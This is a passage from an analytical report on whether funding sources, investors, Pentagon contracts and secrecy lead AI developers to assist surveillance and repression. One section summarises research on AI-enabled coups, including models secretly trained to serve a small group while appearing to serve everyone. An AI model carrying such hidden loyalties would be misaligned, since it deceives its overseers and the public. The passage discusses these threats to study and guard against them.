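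Other claims are forecasts. A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in 2026 requires schools to teach in Mandarin and forbids parents to instil ideas that harm unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce these rules in classrooms and homes. This is plausible, because a model that understands Uyghur or Tibetan could read far more conversations than police translators can. But they describe a future need and do not document a system in use.

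### Four companies

The public record on developers is uneven, but iFlytek, which makes voice recognition software and the Spark language models, has some of the best-documented ties to the police. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the company was helping the Ministry of Public Security build a national database of voice patterns. Procurement notices showed that police in Kashgar, a mostly Uyghur city, had bought 25 of its voice-collection terminals in 2016. The notices do not prove how officers used the terminals, but the police were detaining Uyghurs in huge numbers soon afterwards. iFlytek's largest shareholder is China Mobile, a state-owned phone company. Most of iFlytek's customers have nothing to do with the police, and its biggest business is education.

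SenseTime started as a private face recognition company, with money from investors such as Alibaba and Japan's SoftBank. Until 2019, it owned 51% of a joint venture with a security company in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. In 2021, the US Treasury alleged that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software to identify Uyghurs by their faces, an allegation the company called unfounded. Sales to city governments, including for policing, fell from nearly half of SenseTime's revenue in 2021 to less than a tenth by 2023, and generative AI provided almost two-thirds in 2024. This resembles the pattern in the Beraja studies, where a firm builds its technology on state demand and later earns most of its money elsewhere. But American sanctions and weak city budgets also pushed SenseTime to look for other customers, so the change does not prove that its police work paid for its chatbots.

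The main official accusation against Zhipu is that it was helping to modernise China's military. The US Commerce Department gave this reason when it put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Zhipu's dependence on state investors is public, but no comparable public record shows its models being used in domestic policing. However, most of its 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, where neither the company nor outsiders can easily see how they are used.

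DeepSeek faces the most serious allegations, with the least evidence to support them. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and passed information about its users to the surveillance apparatus, but gave no public proof. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek does store users' data in China, where the National Intelligence Law applies. Chinese agencies can also run its open-weight models without asking the company, so police use of those models is not evidence that DeepSeek helped. Hedge-fund money made DeepSeek financially independent of both the state and customers, but its chatbot was still subject to China's censorship rules.

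### Public developers in democracies

If state funding were the main cause of repression, publicly funded developers in democracies should show signs of it too. The clearest test is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers published the model with its training code, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data, so anyone can check what they taught it to refuse.

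No public evidence links Apertus to surveillance or repression. Its developers depend on public budgets, so under the earlier model the government has complete financial control over them. But Swiss officials could not easily use that control in secret. Parliament approves the universities' money, auditors check how they spend it, the constitution protects academic freedom, and journalists can report a scandal without being jailed. A researcher who refused to build a tool for tracking protesters could keep her job or find another one nearby.

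These checks can take a long time to work. In 1989 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry discovered that the federal police had kept files on about 900,000 people and organisations, in a country of fewer than seven million. Many were left-wing activists, trade unionists or foreigners who had done nothing illegal. The police had been adding to the files for decades without much interference. After the inquiry, people held large protests, and the government let them ask to see their own files.

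Public money in democracies has also paid for intrusive AI. The European Union gave about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested an automated lie detector on volunteers at European borders. When a journalist tried it in 2019 and answered sixteen questions honestly, the system judged four of the answers false. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. An EU court ordered the release of some of them in 2021, and a higher court refused him the rest in 2023. The project ended without border guards adopting the system, and both the publicity and the system's poor performance may have contributed to that.

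Comparing Switzerland with China cannot isolate the effect of funding, because the two countries differ in almost everything else. But SenseTime worked in Xinjiang despite its private funding, and the publicly funded Swiss universities have not become an arm of the police. The important difference is whether people can safely refuse, sue or publish. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is also publicly funded, but it has no elected legislature or free press to watch it, so the Swiss record offers little reassurance about it.

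Apertus has not faced a hard test either, because its larger version performed roughly like open-weight models that commercial firms had released a year or more earlier. An intelligence agency that wanted a capable model would have chosen another. A public developer that reached the frontier would be much more useful to its government, which would then have a reason to pressure it. Apertus is also free to download, so a foreign secret police force can use it without the Swiss parliament knowing.

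## Does money from foreign governments change what commercial developers allow?

Developers that earn most of their money from private customers also take investment from governments, mostly in the Gulf. State funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have bought into OpenAI, Anthropic or Elon Musk's xAI. None of these investors is publicly known to have changed what a developer lets its customers do. But Anthropic's chief executive told his staff in 2025 that the money could make later demands harder to resist.

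### What the Gulf states bought

Abu Dhabi invests mainly through MGX, a company launched in 2024 with the Emirati AI firm G42 and the state fund Mubadala as founding partners. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company.

| Date | Developer | Size of the whole deal | Gulf state investors included |
|---|---|---|---|
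| March 2024 | Anthropic | About $900 million of existing shares | Mubadala (about $500 million) |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | MGX |
| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | MGX, QIA |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | QIA |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain ($3 billion) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | MGX |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | MGX |
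| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | MGX, QIA |

The funds rarely disclose how much of each round they paid for. Mubadala's purchase is an exception because it bought from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange whose sales went through a court. MGX's stake in Anthropic can be estimated from its gain on the shares. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and that by 19 November it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion. A stake is worth more than the gain on it, so if the market valued Anthropic near the $965 billion of its May round, MGX owned at least 2%.

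In October, OpenAI was asking MGX and the asset manager BlackRock for another $30 billion, at a price OpenAI had set itself, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. MGX also invests non-Emirati money. It closed a $49 billion fund in July, and Dina (2026) notes in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that the emirate had never before relied on outside investors in this way.

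### Votes, information and electricity

None of these funds is known to have a seat on a developer's board. According to press reports, the shares Mubadala bought from FTX carried no votes. Since the listing, each ordinary Anthropic share has had one vote, and Anthropic describes a second class, held mainly by strategic business partners, that has none. The founders keep just over half the votes on most matters, so a fund with 2% of the company would have perhaps 1% or 2% of the votes, and no say over the directors whom the trustees elect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. At OpenAI a non-profit foundation appoints the directors, and Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which it merged into in 2026.

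Information rights are harder to establish because funding announcements name the investors but not their terms. Large investors in private companies usually get regular financial statements and sometimes the annual budget, but these rights normally end when the company goes public. American rules also encourage foreign investors to stay passive, because a small stake in a sensitive technology company generally avoids national security review unless it comes with a board seat or observer, access to unpublished technical information, or a role in important decisions.

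Hosting a developer's computers gives a government more direct leverage. In May 2025 OpenAI, G42, Oracle and others announced Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi meant to draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. That November xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. MGX was also one of the first funders of Stargate's American sites, which OpenAI expected to cost $500 billion in total.

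An unhappy shareholder can sell its stake with little effect on the developer, but an unhappy host government can delay permits, cut the power or order local staff to hand over data, as Myanmar's army did with Telenor. The developer could reduce this risk by storing users' conversations, the most dangerous thing to seize, in another country. The Gulf states also have something to lose, because their data centres depend on American chips that Washington can refuse to export.

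### Amodei's memo

Anthropic turned down Saudi investment in 2024, citing national security. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The message is one of the frankest accounts of the trade-off by a developer's chief executive, though Amodei was also trying to persuade employees who might object.

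Amodei's case for accepting Gulf investment began with the amount available. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, quotes him as putting the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more". He thought Anthropic could stay at the frontier without it, but only with much more difficulty. His rivals were already taking Gulf money, which he described as a race to the bottom. If every developer had refused, none would have fallen behind, but once some accepted, refusing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic wanted the capital even though its sales were growing very fast. Commercial competition therefore led it to turn to a government for money without any pressure from that government.

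Amodei admitted that the investment would enrich dictators, but wrote that refusing to benefit any bad person was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He also thought that an investor who might join the next round would gain "some soft power" over the company, and that the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to other things the Gulf states wanted.

In a memo, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed to limit the danger of Gulf investment by keeping it "purely financial". He still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because a government that hosts them could gain military power or leverage over democracies. He expected critics to accuse him of hypocrisy, which he called a communications headache. He had reason to expect this, since The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the memo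 with his 2024 essay arguing that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI.

### Is passive money harmless?

People who see no danger in these stakes can point out that the funds have few votes, want a profit and are easy to replace. MGX owns shares in three competing developers, which looks more like a bet on the industry than an attempt to direct one company. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued for closer ties with Gulf states, warning that they would turn to China if America rebuffed them.

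The most persuasive argument is that a developer can replace the investor. Suppose a fund threatens to withhold $5 billion unless a developer relaxes its usage policy. If the developer refuses, it can sell the shares to someone else. If that buyer pays 5% less per share, the developer has to give up about $260 million worth of extra shares to raise the same amount, which is expensive but bearable for a company that can raise $5 billion. Berk and van Binsbergen's work on divestment suggests that the discount would usually be much smaller in a large stock market.

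Anthropic is now in a good position to refuse foreign governments. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion on hand. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it offered. OpenAI has less freedom, because in November 2026 it was still private and seeking tens of billions of dollars from a handful of backers. MGX had helped lead its last big round, and few other investors could replace MGX in a round of $122 billion.

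The identity of the investor also matters. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirates' national security adviser and also chairs G42. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes research by Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab that linked Sheikh Tahnoun to several hacking and surveillance operations. One involved ToTok, a messaging app that American officials believed the Emirates used for spying. A former G42 engineer told WIRED that AI analysed everything people said or wrote on the app. The app's makers denied that it was a spying tool.

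The Intercept is hostile to the investment, but thinks MGX's stake in Anthropic is probably small and its influence limited. Its main complaint is that Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper condemned China's use of AI to censor and repress people but did not mention Abu Dhabi. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, concluded that the company's anti-authoritarian arguments were more cynical than sincere. A more innocent explanation is that the paper was about competition with China, and the Emirates have no developer that threatens American leadership. But soft power would also produce silence about an investor's conduct, and that silence would not appear in a usage policy.

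### Sales that Anthropic gave up

In September 2025, two days after announcing the funding round that Qatar joined, Anthropic tightened its rules on Chinese customers. It already refused to serve people in China, but some Chinese companies got access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it does not serve.

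An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) also reported. Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of it. That is a larger share of sales than the Pentagon contract Anthropic risked the following February.

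Besides its humanitarian motives, Anthropic wanted to stop Chinese firms from using Claude's answers to train competing models. Washington might eventually have forbidden some of the sales anyway, a risk that Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026) finds in the company's prospectus. OpenAI did not serve China either, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), so Anthropic was not leaving that market to its closest rival.

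Anthropic's reasons for the ban also apply to countries the ban doesn't cover. It argued that companies under the control of authoritarian states can be forced to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. This is at least as true of a company whose chairman runs an authoritarian state's security apparatus, but Anthropic serves customers in the Emirates. The Intercept found internet records showing that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. The records don't show what the staff do with Claude, which may be only routine work such as writing emails.

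### The users OpenAI caught

Developers have published more about misuse by Chinese officials than about the conduct of their own investors. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts that the company banned in early 2025. The users were writing sales pitches and fixing code for a tool to monitor social media for the Chinese authorities. They said the tool looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and passed the findings to embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not confirm any of these claims.

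Investigators traced the accounts to China because the users wrote in Chinese and worked mainland office hours. The volume and variety of the prompts suggested that people were typing them, rather than an automated program. One account seemed to have several operators. The users made detection easier by giving ChatGPT incriminating documents to edit, including an end-of-year performance review.

Closing the accounts cut off the users' help with editing and programming, but it probably did not stop them from using the surveillance tool. The tool's code mostly used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta that ran on their own equipment.

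OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a later set of banned users, one of whom wanted project plans for a social media "probe" to scan for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user's proposal would have tracked Uyghurs' travel by comparing transport bookings with police records. Others asked who was funding a critic's account on X and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and the model returned only public information. OpenAI called these cases a limited snapshot of individual users rather than evidence that Chinese agencies had adopted ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reported bans on more accounts of probable Chinese origin, which had used virtual private networks to get around the company's restrictions and sought help designing monitoring systems.

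These bans cost OpenAI a few subscriptions in a country where it does not sell its services. Banning an agency of a government that invests in the company and hosts its data centres would be a much harder test. A police force with a proper contract would also have no need to hide its location, so OpenAI would not see the signs that exposed the Chinese accounts. Anthropic came slightly closer to that test in April 2025, when it reported banning an influence-for-hire operation whose campaigns included promoting the Emirates as a place to do business. Anthropic did not attribute the work to any government, and the posts were propaganda rather than repression.

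### What evidence would show an investor's influence?

Even The Intercept, which was looking for hypocrisy, does not allege that Abu Dhabi changed Anthropic's usage policy. That is only mildly reassuring, because an investor who obtained such a change would have good reason to keep it quiet. Outsiders know Amodei's reasoning only because somebody leaked it.

Comparing the dates of policy changes and investments is a poor way to test whether the money influenced the policies. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a usage policy with looser rules on political content and plainer wording on police use, less than three weeks before it announced Qatar's investment. But Anthropic said the new police wording did not change what was allowed, and Qatar, a monarchy without competitive national elections, has little use for help with campaign material.

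An investor government would probably ask for an exception rather than a new rule for everyone. The best evidence would be a side agreement with the government's investment fund, or a contract with one of its agencies that omitted the usual ban on surveillance. Such documents tend to emerge through leaks and lawsuits, as some Pentagon documents did. The Emirates have no free press, and a local official who leaked one could face a long prison sentence.

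Researchers can look for some signs of this influence without developers' help. They could ask a model the same questions in Abu Dhabi and in Oslo, and check whether a version built for a Gulf government refuses to discuss the ruling family or agrees to profile its critics. These tests would reveal a change in the model but not a decision to overlook abuse. To detect that, researchers would need developers to publish how many accounts they investigate and close in each country, including countries whose governments own their shares. If a developer regularly closed state-linked accounts in China but never in the Emirates, despite having many government users there, it would need to explain the difference.

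## When does market pressure stop working?

Customers and staff can punish a developer for helping a repressive agency, but this protects people only while the agency needs that developer's consent and the public can find out what the developer agreed to. Both conditions were already weak in 2026, and more capable AI may weaken them further.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Pete Hegseth was exaggerating a little when he told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Claude was then the only frontier model on the military's classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who admitted that replacing it quickly would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified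 work, and the official said one of the three had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its model for "all lawful purposes" in classified work.

Officials were confident that the other two would follow, but people close to the talks were much less sure, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Both did within ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Supplier | Reported terms for classified networks |
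|---|---|---|
| 23 February | xAI | "All lawful use" |
| 27 February | OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", with surveillance wording added in March |
| 27 April | Google | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| 1 May | Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Reflection, SpaceX | "Lawful operational use" |
| 1 May | Oracle | "Lawful use" |

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon's 1 May announcement also included Google and OpenAI, and that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The Pentagon had fewer models to choose from than the list suggests, because Amazon, NVIDIA and Oracle mainly supply computing power, and SpaceX already owned xAI. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies had not yet signed formal contracts.

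Google reportedly gave up more than OpenAI had. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that the company "can't veto usage". Google said it still opposed the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance. By April the Pentagon had two other suppliers and could bargain harder, which may explain the looser terms, but Google's managers may also have cared less about the limits.

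Moving the work took about seven months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In March the Pentagon had given its offices 180 days, so it missed its own deadline of 1 September. Michael said that some users preferred the new models, though he had an interest in saying so.

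Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon by only days in getting an unrestricted model on its classified networks, because xAI had signed before the deadline. Replacing Claude in existing systems took much longer, but the military kept using it in the meantime. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that, after Hegseth's ban, American commanders used Claude to help choose targets in Iran.

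### Why one refusal is rarely enough

Suppose five companies could do a job for a repressive agency, and each had a 90% chance of refusing, whatever the others did. The chance that all five would refuse is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With ten companies it is about 35%, so the agency would find a willing supplier about two times in three, even though each company would be very likely to refuse. For a 90% chance that all ten refuse, each would need about a 99% chance of refusing.

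Real companies don't decide independently. They follow the same laws, hire from the same pool of engineers and read about one another's scandals, so they should tend to refuse together. If they always made the same decision, the chance that all of them refuse would be 90%, however many there were. But one refusal can make the next less likely, because the contract becomes more valuable to the remaining companies and they have seen how the government punishes a refusal. In the worst case, the chance that all five refuse falls to 50%.

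Only one of the four developers that signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 refused the new terms. The estimate of 0.9 is therefore too high for a request to accept "any lawful use", though perhaps not for an openly repressive one.

The number of possible suppliers also depends on the task. Few companies can offer the best model for finding flaws in software, but an agency that wants to sort millions of text messages can use a year-old model. Agencies can therefore switch suppliers more easily for much surveillance work than for tasks that need a frontier model.

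When every supplier agrees, customers lose their leverage too. People who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal could move to Claude because Anthropic had refused. If Anthropic had also accepted, they would have had to use another military supplier or give up the best chatbots, and fewer would have left. In the refuse-or-comply model, the share of revenue a company loses by complying, a, is smaller when its rivals have also complied.

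A company that refuses alone can still have an effect. OpenAI's staff and customers compared its contract with Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI probably would not have added its wording on surveillance without that comparison.

### Can developers refuse together?

Companies could avoid this problem by agreeing not to sell models for domestic surveillance, but American competition law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts have often treated competitors' joint refusal to deal with a buyer as such an agreement.

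A good cause is a weak defence for a boycott under American antitrust law. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that higher pay would give defendants better representation, which was probably true. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal without considering whether it had done any good. In 1978 the court had rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

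The developers' best precedent is a 1982 ruling that protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by Black residents seeking civil rights. Those residents were customers making political demands, not the merchants' competitors. AI developers that refused together would not be seeking higher prices, which would help their case, but they would be competitors agreeing on the terms on which they sell. A court might accept such an agreement, but few company lawyers would advise taking that risk. The Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, is also part of the government the companies would be refusing.

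European law may give companies a little more room to cooperate. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines exempt agreements that only make companies comply with precise bans in binding treaties, such as those on child labour. Human rights treaties protect privacy in much vaguer terms, so a pact on surveillance might not qualify.

Developers have safer options. A company may decide alone whom it will serve and announce the policy, and its rivals may independently adopt the same one. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds all of them, so that no supplier could win a contract by accepting what others had refused. Staff can also organise across companies, as hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees did when they signed the same letter in February.

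### Uses that nobody outside can see

On classified networks, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or enforce its two limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. If he did not know this about one of the most heavily reported events of the war, he is unlikely to learn that an analyst has quietly compiled a file on a protester, and Anthropic's customers would know even less.

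In April, hundreds of Google employees warned Sundar Pichai in a letter that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge because the work was classified. Congress often cannot see whether military AI follows the rules either, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute that favours tighter limits on government power. The institute also doubts that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to check, because the systems belong to private companies.

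The Intercept's lawsuit for the Pentagon's AI contracts produced more than 400 pages in September 2026, fourteen months after the first agreements. Biddle found that, besides selling software, the companies had agreed to brief the Pentagon on future models and join its simulated exercises, and could receive briefings on military missions in return. Later versions of the agreements added new products, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

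The February amendment to OpenAI's contract allows company engineers to work alongside military commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain how OpenAI can check what the Pentagon does with its models, but the government blacked out every word. The xAI and Google papers contain no such section, which may mean that neither company has oversight, but The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on their classified work.

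Even a successful lawsuit did not establish which terms were in force. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the one that called for "minimal refusal rates", but a separate document signed on 6 February appears to accept an expanded version of it (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). People who boycotted ChatGPT three weeks later could not have known this document existed.

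To account for secrecy, the refuse-or-comply model can include a probability, v, that customers and staff find out the company complied. The expected cost of complying is then v(aR + S), where R is the company's commercial revenue and S is the cost of losing staff. In the original example, complying publicly cost $0.6 billion and the contract was worth $0.1 billion. Without any threat of retaliation, the company refuses only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in six. A 10% chance of retaliation raises the expected cost of refusing to $0.3 billion, so the company refuses only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in two. The American telegraph companies kept SHAMROCK secret for thirty years, and executives who expect to retire before a program is exposed may not worry much about exposure.

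Engineers who work at military sites might notice an abuse, but they would have security clearances and could go to prison for describing classified work to colleagues or a journalist. An official inspector with the same clearance can investigate legally, but a company's staff and customers cannot.

### Models that need no supplier

An agency that downloads an open-weight model does not need a willing supplier. OpenAI could close the ChatGPT accounts of the Chinese operators it caught building a monitoring tool, but nobody could take away the copy of Meta's Llama model that the tool relied on.

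Licences for these models often forbid such uses, but with little effect. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms banned military use. Reuters also found a Chinese paper describing the use of Llama in policing. Meta said the military use was unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it.

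Hardware is not much of an obstacle for an agency that mainly wants to use AI for reading. An analyst reads about 15,000 words in an hour, or some 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Reading that much for each of ten million people would take about 200 billion tokens. A server with eight AI chips running a mid-sized model could realistically read 10,000 tokens a second and finish in about 230 days. It would take 5,000 analysts a year to do the same reading. The model would make mistakes, and writing reports would take more time, but a police ministry could easily afford several such servers.

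Commercial revenue does help here, because a developer that sells access to its models has a strong reason to keep the weights private, which also lets it monitor users and close accounts. But other companies make money by giving models away. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, and people who use them need chips, which NVIDIA sells. Reflection, one of the suppliers the Pentagon announced in May, is a start-up that makes open models, according to DW. A government that doubts its suppliers' loyalty has good reason to support such companies, since a supplier cannot withdraw a model the government already has.

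### The intelligence curse

These weaknesses exist with today's AI. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that more capable AI could remove the reason governments and companies care about ordinary people at all.

Their argument starts with a hypothetical AI system that does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. In their scenario, companies first hire fewer graduates, then cut junior staff, and then replace managers as the systems improve. A company that holds back loses business to its competitors. Eventually AI does nearly all the intellectual work, and most income goes to the people who own the AI and other capital.

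Drago and Laine compare a country that gets most of its wealth from AI with one that lives on oil. Most governments depend on taxing people's work, so they benefit from educating their citizens and keeping them reasonably content. A ruler with oil wells can neglect the public because oil revenue doesn't depend on their work. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, its government and largest companies would need people's labour less, and so would need their consent less.

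The same change would weaken market pressure on developers. A boycott by people with little income would cost a developer less revenue, because its main buyers would be other companies, governments and wealthy owners. Those buyers may not mind if the developer also helps the police watch the poor.

Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is inevitable. They expect regulation, cost and cautious managers to slow the process, and prestige and personal relationships to protect some senior jobs. They want developers to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and governments to strengthen democratic institutions. Their prediction of falling wages draws on a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In another version of that model, automation slows before machines can do everything, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

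Researchers also disagree about oil. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that dependence on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. Institutions may therefore protect people who have lost their economic importance, although Norway's workers never lost theirs, because oil made the state rich without replacing nurses and teachers.

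People could probably vote for higher taxes on AI and share the proceeds if the change came slowly and elections stayed fair. But a government that no longer needed its people's work or military service would have less to fear from ignoring an election, and would have better tools for watching the opposition.

### Who pays for the computing?

The best reason to expect market pressure to keep working in the short term is that developers currently need more customers as their models improve. Each generation has required more computing power, and Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion are far more than it could pay without growing sales. Investors will lend the money only if they expect enough people to buy the product.

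Military spending on AI is small compared with commercial revenue. Nine notable AI firms together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Defense Department work in the last fiscal year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Anthropic alone earned almost three times as much from all its customers in one quarter. A developer that lost its private customers to please the Pentagon could not pay for its data centres.

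But a government could choose to spend more. A tenth of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion would be about $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annual rate of sales. Congress is unlikely to approve that much for one company, though it might if it came to see AI as the main contest with China. The need for revenue also protects people only if paying customers object to repression, and it is untested whether the businesses behind much of the growth would. For now, the cost of computing makes a leading American developer unlikely to depend mainly on the state, but it also gives the developer little reason to refuse any particular government contract.

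### When a coup needs fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a more extreme danger, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Coup plotters have always needed help from soldiers and officials, many of whom can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

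Davidson and his co-authors think AI could remove this safeguard in three ways. An army or a ministry could replace its staff with AI systems that obey only its leader. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few people at a developer or in government could keep the most powerful models for themselves and gain an unmatched advantage in weapons, hacking or persuasion. Davidson added in an interview with Wiblin (2025) that an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances without a sudden coup, which is the scenario closest to ordinary repression.

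The argument is still a forecast, and it depends on AI being able to replace people who use force. AI models can already read messages in place of secret police, but they cannot make arrests. As long as governments need officers to do that, some officers can refuse or warn the targets. Surveillance is therefore likely to lose its human safeguards much earlier than arrest and detention.

Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, which the NSA reportedly began using, is already a modest parallel to part of the argument. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the restriction, but the public cannot react to what an agency does with a model that few outsiders have been able to examine.

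Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company can control those systems through AI that is secretly loyal to it. The Pentagon adopted a similar policy for a different reason. Michael told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake because the best developer changes so often. The policy makes it harder for a developer to coerce the government, but it also makes any one developer's refusal easier to ignore. Buying from several providers protects people from a repressive government only if the law sets limits that all the providers must follow.

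### What happens to staff influence

Employees are usually the hardest source of market pressure for a developer to ignore, because it cannot quickly replace the people who know how to train its models. But their influence had weakened even before AI could do much of their work. Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the company's classified deal after news of it leaked in April, and that management did not change course. More than 3,000 had signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018, when the company was less than half the size, so the share of staff who signed fell from about 3.5% to about 0.3%.

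Internal objections can still influence narrower decisions. Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. It signed the much broader classified deal two months later.

If AI takes over more of the research, resignations will hurt the company less, so S in the model will shrink. A commercially funded developer would still have to consider its customers, but a state-funded one would have almost no reason to refuse, because S was its only penalty for complying. Secrecy would also become easier, since a project that once needed fifty engineers might need three. Whistleblowers exposed many of the abuses that led to past reforms, and AI systems are unlikely to replace them if the customer can ask for models that rarely refuse.

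Automation could briefly give employees more leverage. If a hundred people direct AI systems that do the work of thousands, losing any one of them hurts the company more, and they can organise a walkout more easily than thousands could. But a company can pay a hundred people extremely well and choose people who already agree with its contracts. Staff who want lasting limits on government work would therefore do better to get those limits into company rules or law while the company still needs many employees.

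## Which limits inside a country remain when customers cannot restrain a developer?

Most of the remaining limits apply to the government rather than the developer. Laws, purchasing rules, courts and the press can stop an agency even if its supplier is willing to help, but only if somebody outside the agency learns what it is doing and has the power to object. A developer can add a limit of its own by training its model to refuse some requests.

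### What American privacy law leaves out

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant to read someone's messages. It protects much less of what people share with companies. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect customers' bank records or the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court limited that rule, holding that police needed a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's location history from his phone company.

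Defendants can enforce *Carpenter* by asking a judge to exclude the evidence, so detectives who want a conviction have a good reason to follow it. An agency that only wants to know who went to a protest does not need evidence for a trial, and it can often buy the same information.

Data brokers collect data on people's movements, purchases and browsing, largely from phone apps, and sell it. *Unopposed Motion* (2026), which the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT filed in support of Anthropic, describes a broker called X-Mode that paid app makers to include its tracking code. One of the apps was for Muslim prayer, and X-Mode's customers included the US military. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain records held by phone and internet companies, but it does not cover data brokers.

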